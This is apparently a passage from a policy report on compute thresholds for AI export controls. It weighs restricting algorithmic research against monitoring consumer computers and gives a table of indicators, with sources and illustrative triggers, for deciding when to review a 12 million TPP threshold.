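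Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms, although they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. If restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to an illustrative 1.2-fold a year, a threshold lowered to keep pace would take 20 years to reach the level of one RTX 5090, instead of just over three. Critics of the restrictions would have to accept either intrusive monitoring or a threshold that gradually stops serving its purpose.

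A threshold is easier to lower when the rule depends on who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security could lower its 12 million TPP threshold a long way without covering gamers, but suppliers and data centres would have to check many more small customers.

### What to check, and how often

A larger documented run on few chips, or a higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency, is a better reason to lower the threshold than faster or cheaper chips, because it suggests that a dangerous run may now fit below the threshold. The triggers in the table are illustrative and refer to a threshold of 12 million TPP. A reviewer should use the same price source each time.

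| Indicator | Source | How often | Latest reading | Review the threshold if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | Nvidia's datasheets | Every new chip | 60,000 (GB300); 140,000 (Rubin, provisional) | It passes 167,000, so that one 72-chip rack exceeds the threshold |
| Price of a cluster at the threshold | Hashrate Index's server prices, plus 23% for the network | Every quarter | $19 million (B300s) | It falls below $9.5 million |
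| Rental price | AIMultiple | Every month | $1.73 an hour per 10,000 TPP (B300) | It falls below $0.87 |
| Memory per chip | Nvidia's product pages | Every new chip | 288 GB | It reaches 576 GB, which halves the memory floor |
| Largest documented run on a cluster below the threshold | Epoch AI and developers' papers | Every quarter | At least 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP (LLaMA 65B, on 2,048 A100s) | It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP |
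| Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Epoch AI's surveys | Every six months | About 10-fold | The central estimate leaves the range of 5- to 20-fold, or one new method saves 7-fold |
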